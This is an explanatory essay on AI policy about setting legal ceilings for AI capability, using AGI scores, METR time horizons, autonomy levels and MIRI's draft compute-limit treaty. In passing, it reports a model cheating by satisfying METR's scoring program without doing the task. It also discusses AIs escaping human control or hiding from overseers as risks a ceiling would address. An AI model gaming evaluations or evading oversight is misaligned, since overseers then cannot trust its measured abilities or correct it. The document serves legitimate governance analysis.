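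Two of those researchers, Meredith Ringel Morris and Allan Dafoe, later worked with others on a way to measure the unevenness. In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) take a model's result on a task, subtract the human average, and divide by the human standard deviation. This gives the model's distance above or below the human average in the same unit for every task. In their example, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.2 out of 15 on a mathematics competition where people average 6.24 with a standard deviation of 3.5, so it was 1.99 standard deviations above the human average. On a set of visual puzzles, it was 1.02 standard deviations below.

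Their jaggedness index is the standard deviation of these results across tasks. It fell from 1.50 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.91 for Gemini 3 Pro, which improved a little at mathematics and a lot at the puzzles. Whether a newer model appears more or less jagged depends on which tasks one includes. The standard deviation of the ten AGI scores, each out of 100, rose from 27 points for GPT-4 to 31 for GPT-5, although GPT-5 scored at least as high on every ability.

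The index is flawed as a ceiling because a system equally superhuman at every task would score zero, the smoothest possible result. The individual results are more useful, but Morris and colleagues suggest capping them at about three standard deviations so that extreme strengths do not distort the total. Perfect scores on the tests fall below even that cap. A perfect 15 in the mathematics competition is only 2.5 standard deviations above the human average, so a strong high-school student and a machine that solves famous open problems could both get it. A perfect score on the puzzles is less than 1.6 standard deviations above the average.

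### Objections to the score, and what it leaves out

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that an average lets strength in some abilities hide the absence of others. Fourati replaces it with a family of averages that give more and more weight to the weak abilities:

M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the ten scores. When p is 1, the result is the ordinary average, and as p falls, it moves towards the lowest score. For example, with two abilities at 100 and 25, the result is 62.5 when p is 1, 50 as p approaches 0, and 40 when p is −1. Fourati's final score is the mean of these results over all values of p from −1 to 1. With this score, GPT-5 drops from 58% to 24%, and GPT-4 from 27% to 7%.

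The precise figures depend on how zeros are handled. A single zero makes many of these averages zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. If that number were a thousand times larger, the result at p = 0 would double. Hendrycks and colleagues had already conceded the main point in their paper, writing that a system with 90% overall and no memory storage would suffer from a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing all ten scores along with the total.

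Fourati's correction makes the score worse for setting a ceiling. It guards against declaring AGI too early, but a ceiling based on a score that is slow to register ability is lax. A 50% limit would have banned GPT-5 under the ordinary average but allowed it under Fourati's. Using Fourati's average would also give developers a reason to leave one ability at zero.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) criticises the score on different grounds. CHC theory has strong evidence behind it, but that evidence is about people, and *A Definition of AGI* uses its own adaptations of the tests, its own weights and its own pass marks. Morris and colleagues add that nobody has shown that passing such tests makes an AI good at practical work, and that a list of human abilities may miss skills people don't have. When the head of NVIDIA declared in September 2026 that AGI had arrived,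 Gary Marcus, a co-author of *A Definition of AGI*, cited a different test. It consists of ten tasks he chose with the policy researcher Miles Brundage, and a system would have to complete eight of them.

The score also has no fixed relation to danger. Hendrycks and colleagues list AI that can engineer a pandemic, AI that can attack power grids, and AI that can do all of AI research without people, and note that some strategically important types of AI could come before AGI. Morris and colleagues think weak abilities still matter, because a plan to release a pathogen or take over a network needs several skills together. A very uneven system may therefore have to rely on people, which they think arguably lowers the risk of it escaping human control. That reasoning is plausible for an AI acting alone but much weaker for misuse, because a criminal who wants help with a virus can supply the memory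 and common sense that the model lacks.

The AGI score doesn't measure whether a system can act alone. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out that the definition excludes autonomous action and does not state whether answering a tester's prompts is enough. A model could pass all ten sets of tests one question at a time and still be unable to finish a week's work unsupervised. The research group METR measures that ability by the length of the tasks an AI can complete.

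## METR's time horizon as a measure of autonomy

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, defines the length of a task as the time a skilled person needs to complete it. A system's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds with a stated probability, usually 50%. A legislator could use this to set a ceiling, for example by banning any system with a 50% horizon above eight hours. The eight hours measures how hard the task is for a person. The AI is usually several times faster on the tasks it completes, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

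### From timed people to a curve

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One three-second task is to identify which of four files is a shell script. A nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation. An eight-hour task is to get a program that tests trading strategies to run thirty times faster.

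METR pays professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so a task that takes one person an hour and another four hours counts as two hours long. If a task has no valid timings, METR uses an expert's estimate. An AI then attempts each task about eight times (in the original study) or six times (now), and METR counts each attempt as a success or a failure.

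The last step is to fit a curve to the results. Success becomes less likely as tasks get longer, and METR assumes that each doubling of length does the same damage to the odds of success. In symbols:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here p is the probability of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon, and β is the steepness of the curve. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half. Solving for t gives the length of task the system completes with any chosen probability:

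t = h × ((1 − p) / p)^(1/β)

Converting a 50% horizon into an 80% horizon requires β. The LessWrong user tdo (2025) noted in *tdo's Shortform* that GPT-5's 50% horizon was 137 minutes and its 80% horizon was 25 minutes. The ratio between them is 5.48, and (1 − p)/p at 80% is one quarter, so β is ln 4 / ln 5.48, or about 0.815. A hypothetical model with the same β and a 50% horizon of eight hours would have an 80% horizon of 480 minutes × (1/4)^(1/0.815), or about 88 minutes.

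The shape of the curve matters more as the required reliability rises. Toby Ord, in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), considers the simpler assumption that an agent is equally likely to fail in every minute of a task. The chance of success then falls exponentially with task length, as p = 0.5^(t/h). The table applies both formulas to the imaginary model.

| Required success rate | METR's curve, with GPT-5's steepness | Constant chance of failure |
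|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8 hours | 8 hours |
| 80% | 88 minutes | 2 hours 35 minutes |
| 90% | 32 minutes | 73 minutes |
| 99% | under 2 minutes | 7 minutes |

### From two seconds to a working week

In the original study, the horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for o3, released in 2025. Kwa and colleagues calculated that the horizon of the best models had doubled every 207 days. If that continued, the horizon would reach one working month between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

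Growth has since been faster. In early 2026, METR added longer tasks and removed flawed ones, bringing the set to 228 tasks. *METR time horizons now 10x year* puts growth on the revised set at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. METR replaced the set again in November 2026, when *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented results on much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months, which is the same tenfold a year.

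| Model | METR's estimate published | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | about 5 hours | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | May 2026 | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | about a working week | |

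The wide intervals appeared because METR was running out of hard tasks. To find the length at which a model fails half the time, testers need plenty of tasks that it fails. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the revised set as "nearly saturated". Only five of its 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, and METR warns on its own page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The upper end of the interval for Opus 4.6, which Cotra (2026) gives in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, is more than twelve times the lower end, a gap of about 13 months of progress at the current rate of growth. METR's David Rein stressed that the measurement is "extremely noisy", according to Understanding AI.

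Longer tasks are hard to make and even harder to time. METR typically has about four people attempt each task. For 50 tasks of one month each, those attempts alone would take nearly 17 years of skilled work, and some would fail. Models also keep improving while the tasks are being built. METR built a task set called MirrorCode with the research group Epoch AI, and one of its staff says in *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR* that models had apparently solved part of the set before it was finished.

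The November update therefore relies mostly on estimates of how long people would take. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) notes that experts had already estimated the times for 29% of the earlier 228 tasks. GPT-6 Astra's time horizon of a working week combines the AI's measured performance with human times that are mostly estimated.

### Putting the limit at eight hours

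Suppose that in February 2026 a law had banned systems with a 50% time horizon above eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6, at 12 hours, would seem to be illegal, but its confidence interval starts at 5.3 hours. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) suggests that allowing for errors in the human times could lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, which would put Opus 4.6 at 8.4 hours. METR could not rule out a 60% reduction, which would put it at 4.8 hours, so competent statisticians could disagree about whether the model was legal.

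*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an outside analysis from November, reached a similar result. It found that a systematic error in the human times, as large as the usual differences between people, would raise or lower horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Forecasters can tolerate an error that multiplies every model's horizon by the same amount, because it doesn't change the growth rate, but it would shift a ceiling, which depends on the absolute horizon.

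That number also depends on which people METR times. Its testers know the field but have never seen the project, like a new hire or a freelancer. When Kwa and colleagues tested real tasks from METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the people who maintained it. A job that takes a contractor eight hours might take a maintainer 27 to 96 minutes, so a law would have to specify that it uses the contractor's time.

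A model can sometimes complete tasks longer than its 50% time horizon. By METR's formula, the imaginary model with an eight-hour horizon would complete about 21% of tasks that take a person a 40-hour week, and 8% of those that take a month. Its horizon at 10% reliability would be about three working weeks. A user who can recognise a correct result can rerun the model until an attempt succeeds.

Retrying helps less than these percentages imply, because models tend to fail repeatedly at the same tasks. On tasks close to its horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded at around a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. But a model can also be reliable at certain tasks far above its official horizon. According to Cotra's post, the earlier set had 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. The unevenness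 that makes a single AGI score misleading also exists within software engineering.

The right reliability for a ceiling depends on the danger. An attacker who can try a hundred times without penalty needs only one success, so the 10% horizon would be a better guide than the 50% one. An AI that has to run a power grid, or hide from its overseers for a year, must make few mistakes, so the 99% horizon is more relevant. METR doesn't report the 99% horizon. Estimating it would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could ruin the estimate.

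The same proportional increase in time horizon also represents different gains in ability at different points on the scale. Nguyen and Fithian re-analysed METR's data without assuming that a task's difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes humans. They found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Governments that raised a ceiling by a fixed multiple each year, as they might under Plan A, would permit small advances in some years and large ones in others.

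Like the testers of the AGI score, METR needs a finished model, and its evaluation takes at least one to two weeks. That delay is tolerable even when horizons double every 3.6 months, because the longest horizons would grow by only about 10% in two weeks. The trend can be used to estimate roughly when some model's horizon will pass eight hours, but not whether a particular model now in training will pass it.

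### Other fields and untidier work

A horizon measured on software is weak evidence about other work. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. A model could have an eight-hour horizon in programming and a five-minute horizon, about a hundred times shorter, in another field, so a ceiling has to specify which field counts. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds the recent acceleration concentrated in programming and mathematics, where developers can train models by reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers.

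Software is a reasonable field for measuring some dangers. An AI needs to program unsupervised for long stretches to break into a network or do AI research, and METR included cybersecurity and machine learning tasks for similar reasons. Software is a poor choice for measuring the danger of biological weapons, where one good answer to an expert's question might be enough to cause harm. A ceiling based on the software horizon would not restrict chess programs or protein models, because they could not begin most of METR's tasks.

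METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. They come with complete instructions and involve nobody else, and a program can usually mark the result. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether the situation changes while the AI is working, and found that among tasks of the same length, models did worse on the messier ones. In later work, METR found that performance drops substantially when the work is scored as a whole instead of by an automatic check.

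The November update added some tasks that need judgement. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Faisal writes that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while a year earlier every model was clearly below it.

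OpenAI's internal data also suggest a shorter time horizon than METR's tasks do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how its staff use coding agents. The agents finished 46% of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). On this evidence, the agents have a 50% horizon of roughly two to four hours at most and would be legal under an eight-hour ceiling. On METR's tasks, GPT-6 Astra's horizon is about five times that ceiling.

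The gap is wider at 80%. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the companies' internal data with METR-style horizons estimated from other benchmark scores. The estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon of around 16 minutes and 41 times as long as Google's of around 9 minutes. These ratios are unreliable because they compare an extrapolation with tasks that employees chose to delegate, some of which may have been impossible for anyone. Even if the true ratio were only five, a legislator would have to choose between a test that inspectors can repeat and a record of real work that only the company can see. The test is the safer basis for a ceiling because a person planning a cyberattack can pick a clean, checkable goal like those in the test.

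### A model and the software around it

METR measures the time horizon of a model together with its scaffold. Before a full evaluation, its staff try the model on a small set of practice tasks, choose a suitable scaffold, and fix failures unrelated to ability. They also limit how much text the agent can produce. Someone who later writes a better scaffold, or pays for more text, may get a longer horizon from a model that inspectors have already approved. A ceiling on only the tested combination would leave the improved one unexamined, but a ceiling on the model itself would have to cover every scaffold anyone might build.

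The time horizon also doesn't limit the total amount of work. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could divide them up. A ceiling on the horizon would therefore allow any number of copies of an AI, as Plan A's limit on ability does.

Models can also spoil the measurement by cheating, for example by satisfying the scoring program without doing the task. METR searches for such runs with software and has several people review them. In June 2026 it could not give a robust horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which Metavert describes as a case of the model cheating. A regulator would have to decide how to score these attempts. Counting them as failures would shorten the official horizon of a model that cheats often, which would reward its developer.

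### Levels of autonomy

METR measures what an agent can do on its own. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) instead grades autonomy by how much people stay involved, and defines five levels according to the user's role. The table shows how a programmer and an agent might fix a bug at each level.

| Level | User's role | Fixing a bug |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The programmer does the work and asks the agent for a line of code |
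| 2 | Collaborator | They plan the repair together and each write part of it |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks the programmer which solution they prefer |
| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone but asks before changing the live website |
| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything, and the programmer can watch or stop it |

Feng and his coauthors treat an agent's level of autonomy as a design decision separate from its ability. The same model could operate at every level in the table. Many coding tools let the user choose whether the agent asks permission before each command, and turning this off moves the agent up a level without changing the model. A user who approves every request without reading it has in effect made the same change.

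A law that banned agents above level 3 would therefore regulate how people run AI systems without limiting how capable those systems could be. It would also miss much of the danger, because a chatbot can answer a terrorist's questions about viruses while staying at level 1. Level 5, meanwhile, includes harmless programs such as a script that backs up files every night.

Such a law could still be useful where a company runs the model on its own servers. The company can require a person's consent before an agent spends money or deletes data, and keep records for an inspector. Feng and his coauthors propose that an outside body issue certificates stating the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. A regulator could tie these certificates to the time horizon and, for example, require human approval of risky steps for any agent with a horizon above a day.

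None of this binds someone who steals the model's weights or downloads them after the developer publishes them, because whoever runs the model sets the level. A government that wants to prevent such a system from existing has to intervene while the developer still needs thousands of chips to train it.

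## MIRI's draft agreement: a training limit of 10^24 operations

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, has drafted an international agreement that would intervene at that stage. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, until researchers know how to build it safely. The draft borrows many of its provisions from nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. Its main rule is that nobody may train an AI system with more than 10^24 FLOP of compute.

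### Three lines and an exemption

The draft has two lower lines as well, one for further training of finished models and one for monitoring.

| Line | Applies to | Effect above the line |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | any training run | the developer needs approval and accepts monitoring |
| 10^23 FLOP | post-training, including any training of models older than the agreement | ban |
| 10^24 FLOP | any training run | ban |

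A developer training a model above the monitoring line must submit the training code, the data and an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing, after checking that it uses only techniques on an approved list. The coalition's technical body can pause the run if the model shows worrying abilities. It can also permit runs above the 10^24 limit, case by case, for purposes it considers safe, such as self-driving cars or medicine.

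People could keep using existing models, however much compute went into them. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and developers had published the weights of many of them, so no government could recall those. The 10^23 limit on further training is meant to stop people from greatly improving existing models. Heim and Koessler estimated that fine-tuning takes 1% of pre-training compute. By that estimate, the limit would allow ordinary fine-tuning of a 10^25 model, but perhaps not the longer reinforcement learning that has become common since. The limit applies to each run, and runs below 10^22 need no approval, so negotiators would have to add a rule that successive runs on the same model count together.

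Because of this exemption, the most capable AI in legal use would be the most capable model that existed on the day the agreement took effect. If it took effect today, people could keep using GPT-6 Astra, which has a time horizon of about a working week, but if it had taken effect in November 2025, when MIRI published the draft, that model would have been excluded. The draft lets people run existing models because Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that those models did not obviously seem capable enough for their use to bring superintelligence much closer. That judgement becomes harder to defend with each new generation of models.

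If a dangerous model already existed, the agreement would need much more intrusive controls. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, points out that a model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, so inspectors would have to watch even small clusters. Deleting the model wouldn't be enough, because nobody knows how to prove to a rival government that no copy survives. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

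### Why compute instead of ability

MIRI would rather limit AI abilities directly. Its *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that MIRI settled for limiting compute because developers can estimate it before training, so they are unlikely to exceed the limit by accident.

The calculation is fairly simple. Guidelines from the European Commission (2025) include an annex with two methods, one based on the hardware and one on the model's architecture. For the hardware method, a developer multiplies the number of chips by their top speed, the length of the run and the share of that speed the chips achieve in practice. For the architecture method, a common rule of thumb is

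training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the numbers in the network used to process each token, and a token is a word or part of a word in the training data. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Multiplying the parameters by the tokens, and the result by six, gives 3.3 × 10^24 operations, close to the 3 × 10^24 that Scher and colleagues quote. An inspector could do the same calculation from a developer's plans before training starts.

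Researchers have disagreed since 2024 about whether an inspector can judge danger from the result. That year, Heim and Koessler defended compute as a first filter, and Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, argued against it. *Beyond Training* summarises her view as being that the relationship between compute and risk isn't stable, and that more compute doesn't always mean more risk. She also objected that compute thresholds don't account for abilities that emerge from how people use a model after training.

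MIRI concedes much of this. It says compute only "roughly" tracks ability, and accepts that with better data and algorithms, a small training run can produce a more capable model than a large one. It argues that the relationship should hold better under the agreement, which would restrict research on algorithms. This reasonably answers the complaint about stability, but it means the limit would work only as well as the research restrictions do.

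Uneven abilities are a separate problem, because the total number of operations doesn't show which abilities a model gained in training. The Biden administration's Executive Order 14110 partly accounted for this. According to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), it required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, but set the threshold at 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. MIRI's draft has no separate threshold for biology models, though its inspectors would see any trained with more than 10^22 operations.

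### A safety margin below the frontier

The 10^24 limit doesn't mark human level. MIRI compares it with two models near the frontier in 2025, DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10^24. The draft would have banned both, although MIRI didn't think even the best models of the time were dangerous in the relevant sense. A training run at the limit would cost about a million dollars.

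MIRI set the limit this low because nobody knows how much compute it takes to train a superintelligence, or an AI that can do AI research by itself. Scaling laws, which relate compute to a model's training error, don't give the answer, partly because they assume fixed algorithms and data. If governments adopted the draft, MIRI writes, "we would be taking a gamble" that 10^24 FLOP is too little to train a superintelligence with the algorithms and data available when the agreement began. It compares this to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right thing to do is brake.

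A limit below the current maximum has precedents in arms control. Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which required the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships. The comparison is imperfect because this agreement would let everyone keep their existing models.

The margin has a serious drawback if people need AI help to make superintelligence safe. Under Plan A, researchers would spend the pause working with AIs as good as the top experts. Under MIRI's agreement, they would have only the models that existed at the start, perhaps for decades. Scher and colleagues accept this because, like MIRI's leadership as Carlsmith describes it, they doubt that early human-level AIs would be useful and safe enough for alignment research. A limit of 10^24 operations stops too early if people could safely get honest research out of a human-level AI,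 so the choice between the two ceilings depends mostly on whether they could.

### What a fixed limit permits after two and five years

Better algorithms and data let developers reach the same ability with less compute. If the compute needed falls by a factor of r each year, after t years a training run of 10^24 FLOP achieves what would have taken 10^24 × r^t FLOP at the start.

MIRI uses an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) that the factor is about three a year. A fixed limit would then permit the equivalent of 9 × 10^24 operations after two years, which is more than DeepSeek-R1 or gpt-oss-120B used, and 2.4 × 10^26 after five. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement notes that about 30 models had passed 10^25 by 2025, beginning with GPT-4. Without any change in the law, developers could build models well beyond those that the limit originally banned.

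Regulators could lower the limit each year to compensate. Andrea Miotti, then at the AI company Conjecture, had already planned for this in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), which proposed regulating AI systems from 10^21 FLOP, banning them above 10^24, and holding a conference at least once a year to review the ban. As a backstop, the treaty would also have prohibited human-level AI outright, but it included no test for it. MIRI chose the same 10^24 limit two years later. At a threefold fall each year, a ban as strict as Miotti's would by then have been at about 1.1 × 10^23, so MIRI's limit is in effect nine times more permissive. Miotti and his coauthors had meanwhile raised their proposed limit to 10^27 in their 2025 plan, according to *How to Catch a GPU*.

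Lowering the limit works only for a while. To hold ability constant at the threefold rate, regulators would have to reduce the limit from 10^24 to 1.1 × 10^23 after two years and 4.1 × 10^21 after five. The five-year limit is less than half the level at which the draft's monitoring begins. Sixteen NVIDIA H100 chips, the largest cluster the draft leaves unmonitored, could perform that many operations in three days.

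### Estimates from three to sixty times a year

The threefold figure is based on older models. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), Ho and colleagues studied 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the pre-training compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Their data end before developers began training models to reason at length. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites a more recent estimate of about sixfold a year.

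MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) used models from 2023 to 2025 and counted post-training. For each of a series of scores on a benchmark index, it measured how fast the least compute used to reach that score fell over time. The rates of decline ranged from about twofold to 30,000-fold a year, with a median of 16-fold and a weighted average of about 60-fold. The post forecast a 20-fold decline for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

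A range that wide suggests the method is shaky, as a critic argued in the comments on the post. The critic also suspected that the result came from two inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. When the author left both out, the average fell to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16. The critic withdrew that objection and agreed that threefold was too low, but still thought the new figures were too high. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp had reached a certain score in September 2025 with 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, and the critic predicted that some model would match it within a year using about 3 × 10^23. If so, the training needed for the same ability would fall from nearly four times MIRI's limit to less than a third of it within a year.

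Epoch AI collected estimates for pre-training whose error bars ran from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year for all training, with an 80% interval from twofold to 50-fold. The table shows how each rate would affect a fixed limit. The five-year figures for the fastest rates are arithmetic, not forecasts, because nobody has seen such rates last that long.

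| Source of the rate | Fall in compute per year | 10^24 FLOP after two years is worth | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 3× | 9 × 10^24 | 2.4 × 10^26 |
| *From AGI to ASI* | 6× | 3.6 × 10^25 | 7.8 × 10^27 |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10× | 10^26 | 10^29 |
| MIRI, forecast | 20× | 4 × 10^26 | 3.2 × 10^30 |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60× | 3.6 × 10^27 | 7.8 × 10^32 |

There is reason to expect the limit to erode more slowly under a treaty. MIRI's fast rates measure how soon developers can match, with less compute, an ability that someone else reached first. This catch-up is quick partly because of distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a large one. Under the agreement nobody could build a larger model to copy, so distillation could bring new models up to the level of the best existing ones but would not by itself take them further.

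Some progress may also depend on large training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports experiments comparing the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. According to Epoch AI's summary, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in runs of 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Extending the trend to 10^23 gives over 20,000, but the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, so that figure is an extrapolation across five orders of magnitude. If the best innovations pay off mainly at large scale, a cap on scale also limits the gains from new algorithms.

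Researchers also need compute to test ideas for better algorithms, as Barnett (2025) noted. All three effects help the limit last longer, but nobody has measured them under a cap. Recent evidence suggests that a threefold fall would be an optimistic assumption for a treaty.

### How long 16 chips would take

The draft requires owners to move any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into a monitored facility. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would own that many. Smaller clusters can stay where they are, and someone could use one for illegal training.

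An H100 performs 990 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers, the format the draft uses as its standard. At that speed, sixteen H100s would take about two years to perform 10^24 operations. No real training run uses chips at full speed, and at 40% of full speed they would take about five years.

Scher and colleagues at MIRI calculate 730 days by assuming 8-bit numbers and 50% utilization. The chips process 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit numbers, so the result is the same as for 16-bit numbers at full utilization.

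| Number format | 100% use | 50% use | 40% use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 2 years | 4 years | 5 years |
| 8-bit | 1 year | 2 years | 2.5 years |

The draft counts either the actual number of operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. If it counted only the 16-bit equivalent, a developer using 8-bit numbers could do twice as many operations before reaching the limit. Miotti's treaty defined FLOP as 32-bit operations, so read literally, it would not have counted a training run done entirely in 16-bit numbers.

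Two to five years is long enough that someone might notice the project. A larger hidden cluster is more worrying. A thousand H100s at 40% use would reach 10^24 operations in 29 days with 16-bit numbers, and 10,000 would take three days. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, satellites can reliably find data centres down to about 10,000 H100s and may miss smaller ones. Scher and colleagues are unsure whether governments could find clusters of 1,000, and expect clusters below 100 to be quite difficult to find. A higher training limit would make violations easier to see, but MIRI chose a lower one for safety.

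Someone could also train a model on many small clusters linked over the internet. Sixty-three sets of 16 chips have about the same computing power as one cluster of a thousand chips, and *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* finds that recent advances have made this kind of training more feasible. The draft forbids owners from linking small sets of chips in this way and bans research into improving the technique.

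Algorithmic progress helps the violator too. Suppose someone has 16 chips and wants an ability that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today. At 40% use, the run would take five years. If the requirement falls threefold a year, it will be about a fifth as large in 18 months. Someone who waits until then to start can finish the run in just under a year, so they would have the ability about two and a half years from now instead of five.

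### Why the draft also restricts research

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models grows fivefold a year. With a threefold annual gain from algorithms, the combined growth is fifteenfold. A cap on compute would remove the factor of five and leave the factor of three. Measured in orders of magnitude, this would eliminate about 60% of the annual growth, or only about 40% if algorithms improve tenfold a year.

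Scher and colleagues also worry about sudden jumps. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer alone reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. Regulators have time to react to gradual progress, but a discovery like that might leave them almost none. The third danger is a form of AI that doesn't rely on today's neural networks and needs few chips. One commenter on MIRI's post thinks superintelligence might be possible with 10^20 FLOP, or about 27 hours on one H100, and nobody could enforce a compute limit that low.

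The draft therefore restricts research on making general-purpose training more effective, on spreading training across many sites, and on designing or manufacturing better AI chips. Officials would monitor some of this research and ban the rest. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain legal if it didn't advance general abilities. The list of approved techniques limits the value of secret research, because a developer couldn't use a secret discovery in an inspected run.

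Governments would enforce the restrictions by interviewing researchers, tracking where they work and protecting whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical. Governments could keep track of that many people, but millions have basic AI training, and an alternative approach to AI might need only a few of them and ordinary computers. Barnett acknowledges that interviews also become less useful once AI can do the research.

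What counts as research is also hard to define. Epoch AI thinks much of what people call algorithmic progress has come from better data, and notes that one supplier of training data, Surge AI, had over $1 billion in revenue. Paying doctors to write good answers to medical questions could improve a general model without any new technique. The draft's definition of AI methods includes selecting and generating data, so inspectors could object, but they would have to decide case by case.

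The research ban requires inspectors to judge whether a project would "materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence). The compute limit was meant to avoid such judgements, since inspectors can count operations. Under Plan A, a similar question about continual learning goes to two presidents. Under MIRI's draft, the coalition's technical body decides whether a project is banned, subject to a veto by the United States or China. Both countries must also approve any lasting change to the compute limits, although the head of the technical body can change them for thirty days in an emergency.

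### Compute lines already in law

Several governments have put compute thresholds into law or regulation. Developers whose models exceed a threshold have extra duties, but none of the thresholds is a ban.

| Rule | Line | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10^23 FLOP | documentation and copyright duties |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10^25 FLOP | duty to assess and reduce serious risks |
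| US Executive Order 14110 (2023 to January 2025) | 10^26 FLOP, or 10^23 for biology | reports to the government |
| California's SB 53 (since January 2026) | 10^26 FLOP | published safety frameworks and incident reports for large developers |

The EU uses its 10^25 presumption as a proxy to identify models whose abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced ones. The European Commission can also designate a model on other grounds, including its number of parameters, the size of its data set and the kinds of input and output it handles, according to Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General-Purpose AI Obligations*. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) states that the Commission can change the threshold without a full vote in Parliament.

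This flexibility suits a rule that imposes duties. If the Commission wrongly includes a model, the developer does some unnecessary paperwork, and if a model is missed, the Commission can add it later. A ban on training can't correct an omission this way, because the model would already exist.

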